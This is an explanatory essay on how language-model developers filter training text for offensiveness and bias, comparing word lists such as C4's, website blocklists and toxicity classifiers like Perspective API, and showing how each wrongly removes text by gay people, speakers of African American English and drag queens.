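# Can automated rules detect bias and offensiveness in text, and what human judgement could replace them?

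## What offensive, toxic and biased mean, and where text is filtered

A language model is a program that learns to write by predicting the next word in a very large collection of text, called its training data. Much of that text comes from the public web, which includes abuse, slurs and pornography as well as recipes and court judgments. There is too much text for people to read, so developers run automated rules over it and discard what the rules flag. Some rules are lists of banned words. Others are classifiers that have learned to recognise rudeness from labelled examples, or language models that apply a written policy. Social media companies use similar tools to moderate posts, and researchers have tested them more thoroughly on posts than on training data.

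People disagree about how well any such rule can work. Whether words offend depends on who says them, to whom, in what tone and for what purpose, but a rule can usually check only the words.

### Offensive, toxic, hateful, biased

Researchers have never agreed on what these terms mean. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022), a paper on how to define hate speech for a given task, notes that "abusive" and "offensive" often mean the same thing, and that datasets labelled "hate speech" can contain quite different material.

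Here, text is offensive if it is likely to insult or hurt some reader in a given situation. "At least he's finally stopped talking" gets a laugh at a retirement party and is cruel at a funeral. Since the words are identical, offensiveness must be a property of the utterance, meaning the words as said by a particular person on a particular occasion.

"Toxic" is the label that most automated classifiers give. The best-known definition comes from Perspective API, Google's free service for scoring online comments, which defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. "That's the dumbest question I've ever read, go away" would qualify. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, object that this definition depends on a reaction that varies between readers, because a remark that repels some people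 draws others in. The label therefore includes a guess about the audience, although it appears to describe only the text.

Hate speech attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation. "Families of that religion shouldn't be allowed to live on our street" is hate speech, though it contains no rude words. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review of the field, treats hate speech as one part of a broader category, offensive language. Personal attacks are another part, since they target an individual for reasons that may have nothing to do with identity. *AfriHate* (2025), a set of hate speech datasets in African languages, makes a similar distinction in its instructions to language models, but those instructions also define neutral language as containing no bad language, so a friendly remark with a swear word in it fits none of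 the categories.

Bias in text can mean slanted wording or a stereotype, as in "The lady doctor was surprisingly competent." It can also mean an uneven picture of groups across a whole collection, which no single sentence reveals. *What Are They Filtering Out* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) distinguishes two harms, portraying a group badly and hardly mentioning it. Deleting hostile text about a group to address the first harm can worsen the second, because it also deletes mentions of the group.

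### From web page to model

Developers first collect text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, along with pages fetched by the company's own crawler, material from partners, some users' conversations and text written by other AI models. The total exceeds 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, also lists Common Crawl and gives the same size range.

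The next step is cleaning, much of which has nothing to do with offence. Software sorts pages by language, deletes duplicates and strips out menus and advertisements. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a small German model for phones whose developers drop lines with little real prose, remove profane content, and exclude whole websites on a public blocklist that covers pornography, malware, phishing and fake news. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a more elaborate process for a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens. A language model checks for material that the developer's policy prohibits, and every document also gets scores on several measures, including grammar, factual accuracy and safety.

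The cleaned text then goes into pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which the model learns grammar, facts and habits of speech. The open model *Olmo 3* (2025) had 5.9 trillion tokens in its main pretraining mix, followed by another 100 billion chosen largely for mathematics, code and general knowledge. Before releasing the model, developers train it further to follow instructions and decline some requests, a stage usually called post-training.

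Before training, a detector removes documents. During later training, it can score the model's draft answers so that the developer can reward the harmless ones. Once people are using the model, a detector can run as a separate program, called a guardrail, that checks each request or answer and can block those it flags. Developers combine these measures. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content and personal data out of the pretraining text, then training a second copy of the model specifically on safety and merging what it had learned into the final model.

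Filtering mistakes are harder to fix in pretraining data than in a guardrail. A developer can adjust a guardrail the day after it wrongly blocks an answer, but if a filter wrongly deletes a kind of writing before pretraining, the model never learns from that writing, and putting it back means more training. The mistake may also be hard to notice. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers in which developers or researchers filtered pretraining text with Perspective and 61 in which they used it to evaluate language models. When the same tool is used for both, a model that has picked up the tool's errors scores well for repeating them.

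Developers publish little about how they filter text. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and found eight kinds of strategy, among them word lists, toxicity classifiers, website blocklists and human review. They also found that developers now disclose less than they used to. Older projects released their filtering scripts, while many recent reports give only a sentence or two. The 2026 summaries also give little detail. OpenAI writes that it filtered its text for quality and safety, and mentions keyword rules and classifiers only as possible measures against illegal content. Anthropic also describes its filtering under the heading of illegal content. Google is slightly more specific in the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, which lists pornographic and violent material. Most insults are legal, and none of these documents explains what happens to a web page that contains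 an insult but nothing worse.

### Why developers filter, and what Stochastic Parrots objected

Models reproduce patterns in their training text, so developers who want fewer slurs in the output remove slurs from the input. OpenAI (2025) gives this reason for excluding websites known for harmful material. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested the approach by removing all the toxic or hateful sentences, 3.39% of the total, from a small training collection. The resulting model showed significantly less bias and performed slightly worse. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance equally but didn't reduce bias as much, which suggests that the fall in bias came from removing toxic sentences in particular. The models were very small, so the result may not hold for large ones.

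Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues set out the classic objection to word-list filtering in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on the risks of ever larger language models. They criticised the filter behind C4, a filtered copy of Common Crawl, which removed any page containing one of about 400 terms. Most of the terms were to do with sex, and a handful were racial slurs or phrases linked to white supremacy. They granted that this might well remove pornography and some hate speech. But the list also included "twink", a slang word for a slim young gay man that gay people use about themselves, so the filter also removed many pages that gay people wrote for each other. This leaves the data with less text that reclaims slurs (uses them with pride or affection, from inside the group) or describes marginalised people positively.

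Bender, Gebru and colleagues describe the filter as the last of several steps that narrow whose writing gets collected. People in poor countries are less likely to be online. Harassment pushes some groups off the large platforms, and the smaller forums where they gather attract fewer links, so crawlers are less likely to find them. The developers of GPT-2 collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, at a time when about two thirds of American Reddit users were men. A word list then removes more text from groups that were already underrepresented.

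The 2021 paper based this argument on reading the list, without counting the deleted pages. It also noted that nobody had measured what else GPT-3's quality filter removed. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four pretraining filters and three guardrails over sentences from Common Crawl. The automated systems flagged some sentences that human readers would have kept, including a line from a review that praised two characters, one "a blonde baby dyke" and the other a Black drag queen. So the kind of loss that the 2021 paper predicted does occur in real web text, though how often depends on the filter.

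### Four test sentences

Four invented sentences, all mild, will serve to compare one kind of detector with another.

- The picnic sentence: "I'm a proud twink, and my friends and I are hosting the picnic again this year."
- The mayor sentence: "The mayor apologised on Tuesday for calling a reporter 'a stupid cow'."
- The backhanded compliment: "You explained that very well, for someone from your side of town."
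- The arrest sentence: "The man arrested after the shooting had a history of mental illness."

The picnic sentence uses a reclaimed word as a self-description. A stranger who shouted the same word across a street would mean something else by it, and a filter processing a crawled page often has no information about who wrote the text. A moderator reviewing a post can at least open the author's profile.

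The sentence about the mayor contains a real insult, but the journalist is reporting it. Removing every sentence of this type would delete much of the training data's record of who insulted whom and who apologized.

The backhanded compliment has the opposite problem. Every word in it is polite, and "very well" is praise. The insult lies in what the speaker assumes about people from that side of town, and a reader has to infer that assumption to recognize the insult.

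Nothing is wrong with the arrest sentence if it is true of the man in question, but a collection is biased if it contains thousands like it and few about people with a mental illness who go to work and raise children. Bender, Gebru and colleagues cite a finding that gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction are overrepresented in texts that discuss mental illness. A detector that judges one sentence at a time cannot find this bias, because the bias is in the collection as a whole.

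### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about filtering often confuse the questions of whether a text offends, whether a machine can tell if it does, and whether the text should stay out of training data, though the answers can differ.

People may disagree about whether a text is offensive without any of them being mistaken. The backhanded compliment might wound one listener and amuse another. How well a machine can detect offence depends on the information it receives. Even a perfect reader could only guess whether the picnic sentence is offensive without knowing anything about its author. A machine may also correctly predict how a typical reader would react but be wrong about the person addressed.

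A text can be offensive and still worth keeping, so the decision to remove it should depend on the consequences. In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, a reply to the 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, the language researcher Yoav Goldberg (2021) argued that a model trained on text without slurs will fail to recognise them, and so will miss the abuse that a moderator wants to catch. The underlying disagreement is about whether a model should reflect language as people use it or the world as its developers think it ought to be. Goldberg took Bender, Gebru and colleagues to want the second, though some commenters rejected that reading. The two sides are closer on word lists, since both wanted to keep at least some slurs in the data. Goldberg wanted models to learn the language as it is used, while Bender, Gebru and colleagues wanted the data to include the people who have reclaimed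 those slurs.

An experiment in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives Goldberg's position some support. The researchers trained small models on clean web text mixed with increasing amounts of 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. Adding 4chan text made the models more toxic but also better at detecting toxicity. When the researchers then steered the models away from toxic output, those trained on a moderate amount of 4chan became less toxic than those trained on none. A developer who plans to correct a model after training may therefore have reason to leave some toxic text in.

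For their audit, Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students to label sentences by whether they should be removed, and what harm might follow from keeping or deleting them, rather than by whether they were toxic. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. That figure is not an error rate for the web at large, because it rests on two students' judgements and the researchers deliberately oversampled sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The students' reasons are more informative than the percentage. An advertisement for cannabis gummies would insult hardly anyone, but an annotator warned that it might encourage drug use. Plenty of readers would be offended by a sentence accusing the Democratic Party of letting in foreigners to win votes, yet the comment on it was that deleting it would lose a political point of view.

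The arrest sentence shows how much the answers to these questions can differ. It need not offend anyone, no detector could identify a problem from that sentence alone, and deleting it would remove a true statement. A developer worried about how the collection portrays mental illness might do better to add other text.

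## Filtering by lists of words and websites

### How the C4 filter worked

Google researchers built C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, to train a language model called T5. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) describes how they used a few simple rules to clean the April 2019 edition of Common Crawl, which was mostly menus, error messages and other useless text. They kept only lines that had at least three words and ended in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or closing quotation mark. They removed pages with fewer than five sentences, pages with "lorem ipsum" placeholder text, and pages with a curly bracket, which usually means computer code. They also removed repeated passages and any page that a language detector gave less than a 99% probability of being English. They then removed every page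 that contained any word on a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene or otherwise bad" words.

The list came from Shutterstock, a company that sells stock photographs. *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) explains that the company used it to keep rude words out of search suggestions and recommendations. Staff chose entries by asking what they wouldn't want to suggest that people look at, and admitted that this was subjective and varied between cultures. A bad choice did little harm there, because customers could still type the word in full. C4's filter, however, deletes pages that contain a listed word. The English list has 403 entries, according to *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024), a paper on language models and meaning. They include "porn" and "sex" as well as slurs against gay and Black people.

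Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, has published a copy of the code that built C4, which shows how the matching works. The program converts each line to lower case and looks for a listed word with no letter directly before or after it. "Essex" therefore passes, but "same-sex marriage" is a match because a hyphen isn't a letter. A single match removes the whole page, whatever its length or subject, so a court judgment that mentions same-sex marriage once is deleted. Most headlines aren't checked, because the program has already dropped lines without final punctuation.

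Deleting every page that contains a listed word removes long pages more often than short ones. Suppose that one word in 10,000 is on the list, scattered at random. A page of 400 words then has about a 4% chance of deletion, and a page of 5,000 words about 39%. Figures from *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021), an audit of C4, fit this pattern. Applying the word list reduced the corpus from 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens to 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens. It removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, so the average deleted page was roughly three times as long as the average page that stayed.

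Of the four test sentences, the filter removes only the picnic sentence, because "twink" is on the list. If the sentence comes from a club's website, the filter also removes the directions and the list of what to bring. The mayor sentence passes because "stupid cow" is neither a sexual term nor a slur. If the mayor had used an obscene word, the filter would have removed the whole news article. The arrest sentence also passes, as does the backhanded compliment, which is the only one of the four that insults the person it addresses.

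### What the audit found in the deleted pages

Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 pages that the word list had removed and used a program to sort them into 50 groups with similar vocabulary. Sixteen groups, holding 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others contained hate speech, but there were also groups about medicine, law, politics, religion, video games and baby care. The researchers identified the groups by their typical words and didn't judge each page, so the remaining 69% wasn't necessarily harmless, and the audit didn't measure how much of the deleted text was offensive.

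They then looked at which groups of people the deleted pages mentioned. For each of 22 search patterns covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, they calculated the pointwise mutual information between the term and deletion:

log [ P(term and deletion) / (P(term) × P(deletion)) ]

The result is zero if pages with the term disappear at the same rate as all pages, and positive if they disappear more often. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", scored highest, well above words for race and ethnicity. This may only be because those words are common in pornography, so the researchers read a random sample of 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or non-sexual, several of them about same-sex relationships and marriage. The sample is small, so the percentages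 are rough, but they suggest that most of these pages were the kind the list was meant to remove, and that it also deleted a good deal of ordinary writing about gay people.

The largest differences were between dialects. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in what the researchers call Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of pages in White-aligned English. In the finished corpus, 97.8% of pages were White-aligned and 0.07% were African American English.

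These figures depend on a program that estimates a page's dialect from its vocabulary. It was trained on 60 million tweets and census data about the places they came from, not on web pages. If a reclaimed slur makes the program more likely to classify a page as African American English, the same word raises both the count for that dialect and the number of deletions, which would inflate the 42%. The word list also can't explain most of the dialect's scarcity, because the audit's figures imply that African American English would have made up only about 0.11% of the corpus without the list. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's benchmark of seven filters, the same list showed a milder imbalance by gender, removing mentions of women more often than mentions of men.

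Dodge and colleagues concluded that developers shouldn't filter web text with word lists at all.

### Whether developers still use word lists

Some developers kept the one-word rule after the audit. For *Fietje* (2024), a Dutch language model, the developers dropped every document containing any word on their own list. The list includes "idioot", so the filter would remove a Dutch news report about a politician calling someone an idiot. It also includes "pleuritis", a curse in Dutch but also the medical name for an inflamed lining of the lungs. The developers knew that the list was too strict and pointed out that "zak", an insult, is also the ordinary word for a bag. They accepted the losses because they were giving an existing model some extra training on high-quality text and didn't need every page they could find.

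There is little evidence for 2025 and 2026. The small German phone model had a profanity filter, but OpenAI's passing mention of keyword rules concerns only illegal material. In the survey by Stranisci and Hardmeier, only the reports for T5, Falcon and Gemma described word lists or similar rules, and Gemma's mentions only "heuristics", which may or may not include a word list. The survey found no mention of any filter for harmful text for ten other models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. The C4 rule in its original form is probably no longer used for large English corpora, but outsiders can't confirm that. Website lists are still in use, as in the German model.

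### Judging the site instead of the word

Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, describe a corpus of five trillion tokens made for the Falcon models. They rejected word lists because these block medical and legal pages, and toxicity classifiers because these can remove too much writing by minorities. Their filter for adult and malicious material uses only a page's address.

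Penedo and colleagues' filter begins with a list of 4.6 million banned sites, based on a public blocklist called UT1. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), schools usually use UT1 to control what pupils can open, and its maintainer, Fabrice Prigent, updates it two or three times a week with entries found by people and automated searches. Nearly 99% of the entries in the filter's list are adult sites. Only 390, fewer than one in 10,000, are in the hate and racism category. The list therefore mainly blocks pornography and has almost no effect on insults posted on ordinary websites.

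Blocking whole sites makes mistakes rarer but much bigger. When Penedo and colleagues tried the list on 832 million pages, it matched 6 million of them, or 0.73%, with a single entry matching as many as 79,000. They checked the entries that had each matched more than 4,000 pages and found popular blogging platforms and pop culture news sites among them. Fewer than 100 sites were on the list by mistake, but they made up a significant part of what it blocked. Mistakes of this size are easy to find and fix, because checking a few entries restores thousands of pages. A wrongly listed site with 200 pages would not have been reviewed, and many small community forums are about that size.

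For sites not yet listed, the filter also checks the words in the address, at three levels of severity. Unmistakable terms such as "groupsex" ban an address even when they appear inside a longer string. The researchers left short strings such as "ass" out of this level because they occur inside harmless words like "Massachusetts". Words such as "porn" ban an address only when they appear as separate words. Words such as "sex", "webcam" and "escort" count only if at least two of them appear, so an address with just "sex" in it, perhaps a clinic's, is not banned. The researchers chose the words by hand, with help from the pages that a toxicity classifier had scored highest, so the classifier had some influence on the rules even though they had decided not to use it on the text.

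This filter keeps all four test sentences if they appear on a newspaper's website and removes all four if they appear on a banned site. The picnic sentence is less likely to be removed than it was with C4, if the club's site isn't on the list. A website list can't separate the backhanded compliment from sincere praise on the same forum.

Developers have responded differently to the errors in UT1. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) extended the list by blocking any site where more than 0.5% of pages contained forbidden expressions. The developers knowingly blocked many harmless sites to catch more harmful ones. This combines the weaknesses of word lists and site lists, since a few pages with a listed word can remove a whole site. *GlotCC* (2024), a collection of web text in minority languages, used UT1 to label sites but removed none, mainly because of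 the list's false positives. Users of the collection can decide whether to drop the sites labelled as adult, and any harmless sites labelled by mistake are still available.

### The case for simple rules

Lists are cheap and fast. Penedo and colleagues check web addresses before any heavy computing, so they don't extract text from pages that they are going to reject. Dodge and colleagues estimate that rebuilding C4, with all its rules, costs thousands of dollars, which is little for a process that starts with 1.4 trillion tokens of English. This argument for lists is strong, although the estimate doesn't account for the loss of the 42 billion tokens that the word list removed.

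Another argument for lists is that anyone can inspect them, which is true of C4's. Critics could object to "twink" because they could see it on the list. But developers can also hide a list. GitHub stored the banned words for Copilot, its coding assistant, as hashes, which are scrambled codes that a reader can't easily turn back into words. In *Banned*, an NYU article about the 1,170 words, the researcher Brendan Dolan-Gavitt says some entries seem meant more to avoid embarrassment than to protect users. That list controlled a product rather than training data, but a developer could hide a list used to filter a corpus in the same way. Even when a list is public, its effects are hard to predict. Someone reading the 403 rude words wouldn't guess that they remove pages about baby care, and Dodge and colleagues had to build a second corpus to find out.

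A list treats the same word the same way every time, which nobody can guarantee of human readers. But it matters more whether the list treats similar remarks alike and tells different ones apart. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) collects real sentences that contain commonly banned words. One uses "sodomy" in a tirade telling gay people to keep out of sight. Another uses "gays" in a question about whether gay people lack political power. A list with both words flags both sentences. The result also depends on which list is used. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* compared the Shutterstock list with another of 958 words. The longer list contained nearly all of Shutterstock's entries and more than 500 others, so a page could pass one list and fail the other.

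### Why longer lists and exceptions don't solve the problem

Developers can add words to the list to catch abuse it misses. Since one match is enough to delete a page, each addition can only increase the numbers of harmful pages caught and harmless pages lost, or leave them unchanged. Some additions, such as new spellings of a pornographic site's name, delete almost no harmless pages. But those run out, and the remaining candidates are words that people also use innocently. Banning "cow" to catch "stupid cow" would delete most web pages about dairy farming. Banning the whole phrase would keep those pages but miss "silly cow", and would still delete the report about the mayor. No list of reasonable length catches the backhanded compliment, because its only suspicious words are "for someone from your side of town", and people also say that kind of thing kindly.

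*LDNOOBW V2*, a successor to the Shutterstock list, has more than 50,000 words in 75 languages. Its compilers merged lists they found around the web, and they ask native speakers to review the entries. Until someone does, a developer who uses the list to filter a language they can't read can't tell what they are deleting.

To avoid removing acceptable text, a developer might add exceptions that allow "sex" after "same-" or before "education", and "twink" after "I'm a proud". But each exception is another rule about words, so it fails for the same reasons. A pornographic page can use "sex education" as a title, and the exception for "twink" doesn't cover "I'm a twink and proud of it" because the word order is different. Under the one-match rule, exceptions also have to cover every listed word on the page. A long article about marriage law might mention "same-sex couples" forty times and still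 be removed because it refers once to "discrimination on grounds of sex".

Requiring two matches, as Penedo and colleagues do for milder words, works better for addresses than it would for pages. An address contains only a few words, so two suspicious ones are meaningful evidence against the site. A medical page of several thousand words will easily contain two. A developer could require more matches for longer pages, give some words more weight than others, and let words such as "patient" or "court" count in a page's favour. Choosing these weights by hand would take a long time. *Fietje* describes plans to add automatic classification in later versions instead of relying only on a word list.

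## Scoring text with a trained toxicity classifier

### How labelled comments become a verdict

A toxicity classifier learns its weights from examples that people have labelled, rather than having them set by hand. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes one that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built from 127,820 comments on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters marked each comment as toxic or not. A neural network, a program with many adjustable weights, gave every comment a score between 0 and 1, and the training software repeatedly adjusted the weights to bring the scores closer to the raters' labels. The trained network could then score comments that no rater had read.

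A classifier can weigh a word differently depending on the words around it, but it learns to do so only if the training examples require it. If nearly every training comment containing "idiot" is an insult, the classifier isn't trained to treat "what an idiot I was" differently.

Developers still have to decide how to use the score. A website can sort comments by score so that moderators read the highest-scoring ones first. A filter for training data has to keep or delete each document, so the developer picks a threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, the filter deletes a document that scores 0.71 and keeps one that scores 0.69.

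Perspective API is the best-known classifier of this kind. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 and trained it on millions of comments, including some from New York Times forums. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it covered 18 languages and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. It closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool, and offers users no direct help in moving to another one. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can still compare other detectors with it after the closure. They have also asked Jigsaw to release the models.

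### What a Perspective score means

Under Perspective's definition, a toxic comment has to be both rude and likely to drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions to annotators required only one of the two. "Bloody hell, what a goal!" is coarse but won't drive anyone out of a football forum. It doesn't meet the definition, but an annotator following the instructions could have marked it as toxic. The model learned from the annotators' labels, so its scores cover more than the definition suggests.

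Perspective also scores each text with no information about the author, the person addressed or the earlier conversation. It reads only the first 501 characters, or roughly 85 words, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues say the published documentation leaves out. Few online comments are longer than that, but most web pages are, so a developer who submits a whole page gets a score for only its opening. The developer could instead split the page into pieces, about 60 for a page of 5,000 words. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless pieces, and its mistakes are independent of each other, a harmless page of that length has about a 95% chance of containing at least one flagged piece. Deleting pages for a single flagged piece therefore causes the same problem with long pages as C4's word list.

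People often misread the score. Hartmann and colleagues write that it doesn't correspond to agreement between annotators, to how severe the comment is or to how common toxic comments are. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), a study of tweets, nevertheless explains that a comment scores 0.6 if 6 out of 10 raters labelled it toxic, though no rater has seen a new comment. Even a score that did match the raters would give only the share of them who disliked a comment out of context, not the share of its actual readers who took offence.

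Jigsaw adjusted the scores on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, so a score gives the model's confidence if toxic and harmless text are equally common. Suppose a comment with a score of 0.7 has a 70% chance of being toxic in such a dataset, or odds of 7 to 3. In a collection where only 1% of the text is toxic, the odds that a randomly chosen comment is toxic are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. The odds for the comment that scored 0.7 therefore fall to 7 to 297, a chance of about 2.3%.

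### Why most flagged documents can be harmless

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of toxic documents and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. In a collection of 1,000,000 documents, of which 1% are toxic, it would catch 9,000 toxic documents, miss 1,000, and wrongly flag 49,500 harmless ones. Only about 15% of the 58,500 flagged documents would be toxic.

In general, if a fraction *p* of the documents is toxic, and the classifier flags a fraction *c* of the toxic ones and *w* of the harmless ones, then

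share of flagged documents that are toxic = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*w*)

With the same error rates, how often the classifier's flags are correct depends heavily on *p*. In the test set that Dixon and colleagues used, 9.6% of the comments were toxic, and about two thirds of this classifier's flags would be correct. In a set that was half toxic, 95% would be. A developer who has seen only the 95% figure will greatly overestimate how often the flags are correct on ordinary web text.

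Raising the threshold makes the flags more reliable but lets more toxic text through. The table below shows by how much, assuming the scores of toxic and harmless documents follow bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Toxic documents caught | Harmless documents flagged | Share of flagged documents that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9,000 (90%) | 49,500 (5%) | 15% |
| Higher | 6,400 (64%) | 4,950 (0.5%) | 56% |
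| Highest | 3,600 (36%) | 495 (0.05%) | 88% |

The best row depends on what the developer wants to avoid. A developer with more text than they can use may accept losing 5% of the harmless documents to remove 90% of the toxic ones. That is reasonable if the lost 5% resembles the rest of the collection.

The usual measure of a classifier's quality is its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It doesn't depend on the threshold. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) gives Perspective's AUC as 0.97 to 0.99 and treats that as good enough for sorting documents. The imaginary classifier in the table has an AUC of about 0.98, but 85% of the documents it flags at its original threshold are harmless.

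No threshold can separate two texts correctly when the classifier ranks them in the wrong order. The mayor sentence contains "stupid cow" and the backhanded compliment contains no rude word, so a classifier will probably score the mayor sentence higher, even though it is a news report and the compliment is an insult. Any threshold low enough to remove the compliment would then remove the news report too. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that tried every threshold on tweets by members of the US Congress, comparing Perspective's classifications with the labels of people who had marked the uncivil tweets. The best F1 score, which is high only if a detector both catches most of what it should and flags little else, was 0.33 out of 1. Incivility in politics isn't quite what Perspective was built to detect, which may partly explain the low score.

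### Harmless sentences that name a group

Early versions of the Wikipedia classifier gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw traced the error to the training comments, where "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about a tenth of the comments were toxic, as in the test set, then more than half of those containing "gay" were toxic. The word predicted toxicity in that data, which had too few harmless uses to train the network to distinguish them.

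The public version of Perspective made the same mistake. Engadget's *Google’s comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017) reported that the tool scored "I am a gay black woman" as 87% toxic and put "I am a man" among the least toxic phrases. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) notes that toxicity classifiers classified "Some people are gay" as toxic but not "Some people are straight".

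Dixon and colleagues tried to correct the error by adding harmless examples. They took 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words, and matched them by length because toxic comments tend to be short. To test the result, they put 51 identity terms into templates such as "I am ___" and "I hate all ___", which produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They then added up how far the false positive rate for each term differed from the overall rate:

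Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

Here FPR is the share of harmless sentences that the classifier flags, and FPRₜ is the same share for sentences with the term *t*. A sum of zero would mean the classifier wrongly flags harmless sentences equally often for every term. The extra passages reduced the sum from 74.13 to 52.94 (29%), with almost no loss of quality on ordinary comments. Adding 4,620 random passages instead raised it slightly, to 77.72, so the improvement came from the harmless uses of those words. But more than two thirds of the imbalance remained, even on very simple sentences built around words the researchers had chosen themselves.

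Perspective later did well on tests of this type. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* reports an AUC between 0.96 and 1.0 for every identity term in English and concludes that the scoring is unbiased, but high AUCs for each term don't necessarily show that. Dixon and colleagues describe an imaginary classifier that gives all comments about short people higher scores than similar comments about tall people. Within each group, toxic comments still usually score higher than harmless ones, and the AUC is 0.93. Yet many harmless comments about short people score higher than toxic comments about tall people, so a single threshold treats the two groups very differently. If the figures for Perspective compare only sentences with the same term, they can't reveal this problem. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, 2019) proposed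 measures that compare the distribution of scores between groups, and a test set of real comments to replace the templates.

### African American English and drag queens' tweets

Developers can list identity terms and test them one by one, but a dialect is harder to test because it differs in many small ways. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on two widely used collections of labelled tweets and counted their mistakes by dialect. The first classifier mislabelled 46.3% of the harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, but only 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The second mislabelled 26.0% and 4.5% as abusive, respectively.

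Overall accuracy would have hidden the first classifier's poor performance on the minority of African American English tweets that were harmless. The classifier was correct on 94.3% of African American English tweets and 87.5% of white-aligned English tweets, probably because annotators had labelled so many of the African American English tweets offensive that "offensive" was usually the expected answer.

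Sap and colleagues estimated dialect with the same vocabulary-based program as the C4 audit, so their figures share its weakness. They therefore also ran the classifiers on tweets by 3,184 white people and 374 African Americans who had stated their race in a survey. The first classifier labelled tweets by African Americans offensive 1.5 times as often as those by white people. This counts as bias only if the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average, which the researchers assumed but didn't test. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found racial bias in classifiers trained on five sets of Twitter data, so the problem wasn't limited to one dataset.

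Perspective could make the same error over a single word. Sap and colleagues report that it gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, although speakers of African American English understand both as harmless. The correlation between African American English and Perspective's toxicity score was 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labelled collections, but only 0.06 in a random sample of tweets (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The first labelled collection began with a search for terms from a database of hate speech, so it contained far more of the words that a classifier tends to misjudge. Perspective's mistakes on this dialect were probably severe where such words occurred and slight elsewhere.

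Drag queens use many of these words with each other. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) ran Perspective on tweets by prominent American drag queens. It rated a significant number of their accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. In *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance*, Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues (2022) discuss one of the tweets, in which a drag queen congratulates a friend: "So proud of this bitch. Love seeing you on @AmericanIdol." Linguists call this mock impoliteness, the use of rude words in a situation that makes them inoffensive.

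Perspective's definition doesn't help an annotator with such a tweet. Díaz and colleagues note that someone who reads it without context may be unable to tell it from real rudeness. Someone who has the context but doesn't know how drag queens talk to each other may still assume the remark would drive people away. Either annotator would label it toxic in good faith.

The comparison between accounts shows that the classifier scores the drag queens' tweets too high and racist tweets in polite language too low. Raising the threshold to keep the drag queens' tweets would let more of the racist tweets through. The comparison doesn't measure how many friendly tweets a filter would remove at a given threshold.

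### Names and insults from other countries

In *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) looked for words that Perspective misjudged outside the United States. Perspective scored "Motherfucker, let it go!" at 0.97, but only 0.10 when the first word was replaced with its Hindi equivalent, "madarchod", in Latin letters as Indians often write it online. It also scored a sentence containing "presstitutes", an Indian insult for journalists, at 0.18, but the same sentence with "prostitutes in the press" at 0.71.

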